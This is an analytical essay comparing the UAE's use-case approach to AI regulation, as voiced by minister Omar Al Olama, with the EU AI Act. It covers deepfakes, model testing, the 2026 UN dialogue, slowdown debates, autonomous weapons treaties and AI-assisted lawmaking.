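The UAE has moved faster than the EU on robotaxis. WeRide already had its preliminary national licence when Uber said in September 2024 that it would use the company's cars in Abu Dhabi that year, according to The National (2024). The EU is still amending its vehicle approval rules to let manufacturers produce automated vehicles in unlimited numbers, starting with automated parking systems, according to the law firm Ashurst. If Europe is slow to allow robotaxis, the AI Act is not the main reason. Vehicle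 approval rules are the sort of sectoral rules that Al Olama favours.

The difference is much greater for a general chatbot. In the EU, its provider must make clear that users are talking to a machine and mark what it generates as AI-generated. The company behind the model has documentation and copyright duties, and must also test for serious dangers if the model is above the computing threshold. If an employer then adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer becomes responsible for a high-risk system, and the original provider must help with documents and technical access. A large loophole lets the provider avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

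In 2025, no UAE federal law required anyone to test a general-purpose model before releasing it. A bank in the financial centre that used the chatbot on customers' data would have to follow Regulation 10. The child safety law, which makes digital platforms check ages and filter content, would probably apply if children used the chatbot. These rules address real problems, but none requires a check on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

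Al Olama is most willing to be strict about deepfakes. At the Gitex technology fair, probably in October 2023, he said governments should be heavy-handed where technology could do harm, as with deepfakes, and encourage its positive uses, according to the reporter Kathy Gibson. Emirati law already matches that advice. The cybercrime law lets courts imprison someone who alters a picture or recording to defame another person. In September 2025, the UAE Media Council also warned that nobody may use AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval.

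The EU mostly requires disclosure. A broadcaster that airs a fake video of a politician has to say that it is fake, though a discreet notice is enough for obvious satire. The Emirati rule is stricter. A satirist needs permission even if he clearly labels his work, so the rule protects officials from ridicule as well as protecting voters from deception.

The EU has gone further on sexual deepfakes. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans people from using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It also bans companies from selling a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company may still develop a model that is technically able to make such images. The rule targets a particular harm but can apply before a user causes it, and Al Olama could adopt it without giving up his main argument.

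### Does the Act hold Europe back?

In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), Philip Meissner, a management professor, argues that the Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI". That is true, but it doesn't show that the Act has made Europe weaker. Most of the high-risk rules had not begun to apply when he said it, so any harm from them could only have come from the cost of preparing for them and the uncertainty they caused. Both problems are real, as the EU admitted when it postponed the rules, but they can't explain why Europe was behind before the Act existed.

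Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) call the argument about innovation a red herring and blame Europe's bureaucracy, which they consider a separate problem. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, so his view is to be expected. Sten Tamkivi's view counts for more because he invests in start-ups, and he would gain from the EU removing the rules if they were holding start-ups back. The British politician Clement-Jones adds in *AI regulation does not stifle innovation* that many firms hesitate to adopt AI because they don't know who is liable when it fails. If he is right, clear rules could bring the faster adoption that Al Olama wants. But vague or late rules would slow adoption, and the EU has had both vague rules and late ones.

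### Models or uses

The main objection to regulating only uses is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Thieves could steal a model that can help an amateur design a pathogen. Its developer might also publish it for anyone to download, and no government could recall the copies. Making a bioweapon is already illegal, but that law mostly works after someone has tried. The model should be tested and secured before release, when only its developer can do so.

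According to Gibson, Al Olama said at Gitex that biotechnology was what kept him awake. He worried that someone would create something invisible that spreads quickly, "and, by the time we catch it, it is too late". He thought AI could help create such a threat. It is hard to see how a rule about how AI is used would prevent this.

Fixed categories are a problem for the EU too. Its lawmakers designed the Act's risk levels before generative AI, and models with many functions do not fit them well, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation*. The EU added separate duties for models, but a government that had only use categories would have no other rules to apply when a model did not fit them.

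Defenders of use-based rules reply that a model's abilities are not yet a harm. In *How to regulate AI without stifling innovation* (2023), Timis compared imposing extra rules on general-purpose models without assessing their actual risk to giving a speeding ticket to someone in a parked car. He also pointed out that existing laws already cover AI, since Italy's data protection authority had just restricted ChatGPT without any AI Act. Both points are weak. Governments regulate cars before anyone drives them, by requiring brakes and crash tests. And Italy used the General Data Protection Regulation, which is itself a horizontal law that applies to nearly every use of personal data.

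A better reply is that governments are bad at identifying dangerous models. The EU's threshold measures how much computation went into training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become more dangerous than an older one above it, while harmless models undergo tests they don't need. This is a good reason to revise the threshold often and assess models' abilities directly, but not to abandon all duties.

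*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine how a company tests and protects all its work, including systems it has not released. This would suit Al Olama better than the EU's approach, because a law for a few large developers would not govern all of AI, just as a banking law does not govern all uses of money. It also fits his remark at Gitex that building AI capable of significant damage was still too expensive for most actors. If he is right, the law would need to cover only a few companies.

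## Outcomes, company accountability and weapons, 2026

On 6 July 2026 Al Olama spoke in Geneva at the opening of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In 2023 he had asked for a global treaty and for a UN-like body of scientists to work out what AI could do, and the UN now had such a panel. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, by itself or in the hands of people who meant harm.

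Al Olama asked delegates to be cautiously optimistic, The National reported, and said that AI could become "tyrannical" unless "the many ... not just the few" had access to it. He wanted countries to spread AI infrastructure throughout the world. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the same meeting that access alone was not inclusion, and that 2.2 billion people still had no basic internet connection.

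Wide access to the best AI makes it harder for a few companies or governments to use it to dominate everyone else, but it also makes the technology available to people who want to do harm. In 2023, Al Olama himself worried that AI would help someone create a new disease.

### From uses to outcomes

Al Olama also described his approach in a new way, calling for a shift "from regulation to governance of impact and outcomes". That wording comes from the English account by the state news agency WAM, published in Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The agency's Arabic account, published in Al Bayan's *عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي للأمم المتحدة* (2026), describes a shift away from "regulating technology". The English could mean that governments should have fewer binding rules, while the Arabic only repeats his old view that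 they should not regulate AI as such. The Arabic is probably closer to what he meant, since he has never opposed all regulation.

Governing outcomes is different from governing uses. In hiring, for example, a use-case rule would name software that ranks job applicants and might require its maker to test it for bias before any employer could buy it. An outcome rule would forbid employers to turn down women more often than equally qualified men, whether they used a hiring program, a general chatbot or paper applications.

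Outcome rules therefore solve a problem with his earlier argument, since they don't depend on officials foreseeing every dangerous use.

Outcome rules require someone to measure the outcomes. If a program rejects an applicant, she may never learn that a program was involved or how it treated other applicants. Outcome rules also tend to take effect after the harm, when a court can still compensate a rejected applicant but can do nothing useful about an epidemic.

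A government could instead ask for evidence about outcomes in advance. For example, it could license a robotaxi only if it had fewer accidents per kilometre in trials than human drivers do. This works for accidents frequent enough to measure in trials, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a more preventive measure, a pledge on AI and children that included safety testing. The UAE also sometimes regulates before seeing outcomes. It had recently banned children under 15 from social media.

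Al Olama also wanted governments to concentrate less on individual models and more on "ecosystems" that bring together governments, critical sectors and society. This makes sense for many harms, because the same model may be safe in a hospital where a doctor checks its advice and dangerous in one where nobody does. But looking at ecosystems does not replace the tests and security that only a model's developer can provide.

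Finally, he called for an independent judiciary "to ensure that institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* took this to mean judicial mechanisms that would oversee AI across borders. Courts are well suited to judging outcomes, but an international court also needs a law to apply and countries that agree to obey it. The proposal therefore depends on the treaty he had wanted since 2023.

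### Companies that call themselves laboratories

That autumn, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it, Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Amodei also called for AI development to slow down for the sake of safety. Altman and Elon Musk supported him and President Trump opposed him, Peljto (2026) wrote in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, published in the Serbian newspaper Danas. Employees of leading AI companies wanted a slowdown too, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

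Emirati officials rejected the idea. On 6 October Faisal Al Banai, an adviser to the UAE president, dismissed it at an AI fair in Abu Dhabi as "bla, bla" and said that everyone was moving ahead at full speed. Al Olama gave a longer answer in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, which Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reported two days later. He said that the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, and that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong approach. He described the country's position as "cautious optimism" and thought the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic.

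Discussing the recent leaks and break-ins at AI laboratories, he said people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. He accepted that there were risks but did not expect them to end in ruin. Yet in January 2024 he had written that governments must not wait for a catastrophe, such as cyber threats that kill many people. AI has become far more capable since then, so he would need a good reason to be less worried now, and Al Bayan doesn't report one.

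A better argument against a slowdown is that nobody could enforce it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Al Banai's remark that everyone is going full steam ahead suggests a similar worry. That worry may be a good reason for the UAE not to slow down alone, but it does not justify refusing to slow down if others do.

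Al Olama criticized AI companies for calling themselves "laboratories". He said the word wrongly suggests that they are non-profit bodies that work for the public good and have no liabilities, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He concluded that the debate should be about holding these companies accountable, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

This differs from what he had argued since 2023. A rule about hiring applies to employers, and a rule about robotaxis applies to those who build and run them. Holding OpenAI or Anthropic accountable puts the responsibility on the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers may use it for almost anything. That is closer to the EU's duties for model providers, and closer still to Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the large developers as companies.

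Others held similar views. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just said that AI laboratories must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that he would not slow down either (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

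These suspicions are reasonable, but a company may have selfish reasons for giving a true warning. If companies want to write their own safety rules, the obvious answer is for governments to write them instead.

Al Olama was wrong, though, to think that the debate about accountability could replace the one about danger, because the right kind of accountability depends on how bad the harm could be. If the worst a chatbot can do is give a customer bad tax advice, the customer can sue. But if it could help someone kill thousands of people, the damages would exceed what any company could pay, and the government would need to check the model before its release. Al Olama didn't say in the interview whether he wanted lawsuits, fines or inspections.

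Al Olama said that the UAE already had proactive rules that were not restrictive, and that no other country had such finely judged legislation. He claimed these rules kept AI from getting out of control or spreading misinformation. This is hard to believe, because rules can't keep a technology under control without restricting someone, and the UAE had no federal testing rule for general-purpose models in 2025.

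### Agreement on weapons

On 14 October, *'Minimise catastrophes'* (Christou, 2026) reported a more cautious Al Olama, who said the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems. Warner's report of his earlier speech at a defence conference does not include this call.

Weapons fit his use-case argument well. Governments could ban machines that choose and kill human targets on their own, and still allow the same vision software in cars. However, compliance would be difficult to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human's permission to fire may need only a software update to fire without it. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told delegates in Geneva in 2025 that almost everything was becoming a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, according to The National's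 *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (2025).

Al Olama was right to single out the major powers, because a treaty without them would not bind the countries with the largest arsenals. But those powers were far from agreement. At a UN meeting in 2025, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Pakistan's defence minister told the same meeting that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

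The main talks on such weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also covers landmines and blinding lasers. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York asked countries to start negotiating a binding agreement at the convention's review conference in November. At the November talks, countries committed to developing regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russian opposition had weakened the text and that rights groups had wanted more.

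The convention works by consensus, which Al Olama also asked for. Consensus makes powerful countries more likely to keep to a deal, but it lets any of them block one. In 1997 the countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines avoided this problem by signing their own treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Countries could do the same for autonomous weapons, but Al Olama most wants those three to agree.

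A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover much of what armies do with AI, such as using software that recommends targets to a human commander. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, governments have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, including at a series of summits outside the UN.

The major powers might find it easier to share information than to accept limits. Bessent said the United States would propose a system with China for warning about AI incidents, according to Stan. It could keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunctioning software for an attack, though it would not stop anyone from building a weapon.

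### The UAE's position abroad

The UAE's foreign policy on AI goes further than Al Olama's speeches. His office and Sharaf's wrote it together, and the Cabinet approved it in October 2024, as the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024). Its six principles (advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security) are too general to settle any dispute, but the policy also contains two fairly specific proposals.

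The UAE wants AI tools to have "built-in checkpoints" that allow governments to enforce ethical standards. It also supports international rules that would hold a country responsible for developing AI tools that could do harm or destabilise others.

Both proposals apply to AI tools themselves rather than to particular use cases. A checkpoint is part of the tool, whatever its owner does with it, and a country would be accountable for developing a harmful tool even if nobody had used it. The policy therefore covers dangerous models that Al Olama's main argument leaves out.

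Governments disagree about ethics, so the same checkpoints that let one government stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb could let another stop it from criticising the president. The proposal would be safer if an independent court had to approve each government's demands.

In November 2026 the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial in favour of multinational regulation, lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Because China, Russia and the EU's members are not on that list, the declaration is not the agreement between major powers that Al Olama called for in October.

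### Faster laws

In Geneva Al Olama also promoted what he called the world's first AI-powered "Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem", which is meant to speed up lawmaking and improve the quality of laws. When the Cabinet approved the system in April 2025, it said the software would map all federal and local laws, link them to court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest amendments.

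If the government wanted to allow delivery robots on pavements, officials would have to find every law that defines a vehicle, assigns liability for injuries or controls the use of pavements, and then draft changes that don't contradict one another. AI can do much of this quickly. It could also help officials govern outcomes by showing them that accidents had risen after a rule changed.

But searching and drafting are only part of the work. Late technical standards delayed the EU's high-risk rules, and faster drafting would not have prevented that. Lawmakers also need time to argue about who should bear the costs of a rule.

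On 14 October Al Olama said that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gets broader decision-making powers, according to Ibrahim's *AI must earn trust before being granted broader powers* (2026). This is a sound principle, and the use of AI to propose laws is a good place to apply it. A minister who signs an AI's draft without time to study it has handed over some of his power, even if his signature is still required.

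In Geneva, Al Olama said that the UAE would bring agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, into 50% of government operations within two years. This timetable is in tension with the principle that AI has to earn trust first, because officials can't know in advance that half of their operations will be ready by then.

A more basic objection is that the UAE's laws already face little opposition. The President and the Cabinet can make laws by decree, and the Federal National Council, a partly elected body, can advise on bills but cannot block them. The UAE saves time partly by giving opponents less chance to find mistakes than other countries do.

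Al Olama could reply that the government consults people in other ways, as it did on its data protection bill, and that a government that can pass laws quickly can also repeal them quickly. Both replies have some force, and the EU's experience shows that long debate doesn't guarantee workable rules. But the government chooses when to consult and whether to listen, and quick repeal only helps if officials learn that a law is failing and care about the people it hurts. Governing by outcomes makes this more important, because it works only if people can report bad outcomes without fear, including those that embarrass the government.

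### Investor and rule-maker

The Emirati state has also invested heavily in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, has invested in OpenAI, so the state would share the cost of some of the accountability Al Olama wants. Al Banai, who dismissed the slowdown, also leads the government research council behind the Falcon language models.

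The UAE's economic stake in AI may grow. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a conference in Dubai in October 2026 that the country had a chance to export intelligence rather than energy. Al Olama told the same conference to expect disruption in both the public and private sectors. A government that hopes to replace its oil income with AI has a reason to regulate AI companies leniently.

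Al Olama's remarks on data centres show how the two roles can mix. On 15 September he told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, that data centres were now "more important than bridges", according to Stan (2026), in *UAE minister*. Benioff said Salesforce had lost both its UAE data centres on the first day of the war in the region. Al Olama said the UAE would change its data centre requirements and stop promoting their locations.

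Hiding likely targets is sensible during a war, and here the state's interest as an investor matches the public's interest in safety. But Al Olama was announcing a rule change while reassuring a customer, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check how much power and water the sites use.

A state can regulate companies well even when it owns them. An owner can find out things that a company would hide from an inspector, and can order changes without waiting for a new law. Norway owns most of its largest oil company and still regulates the industry through separate agencies. The UAE could similarly give an independent regulator the power to inspect AI developers, including state-owned ones, and to publish its findings.
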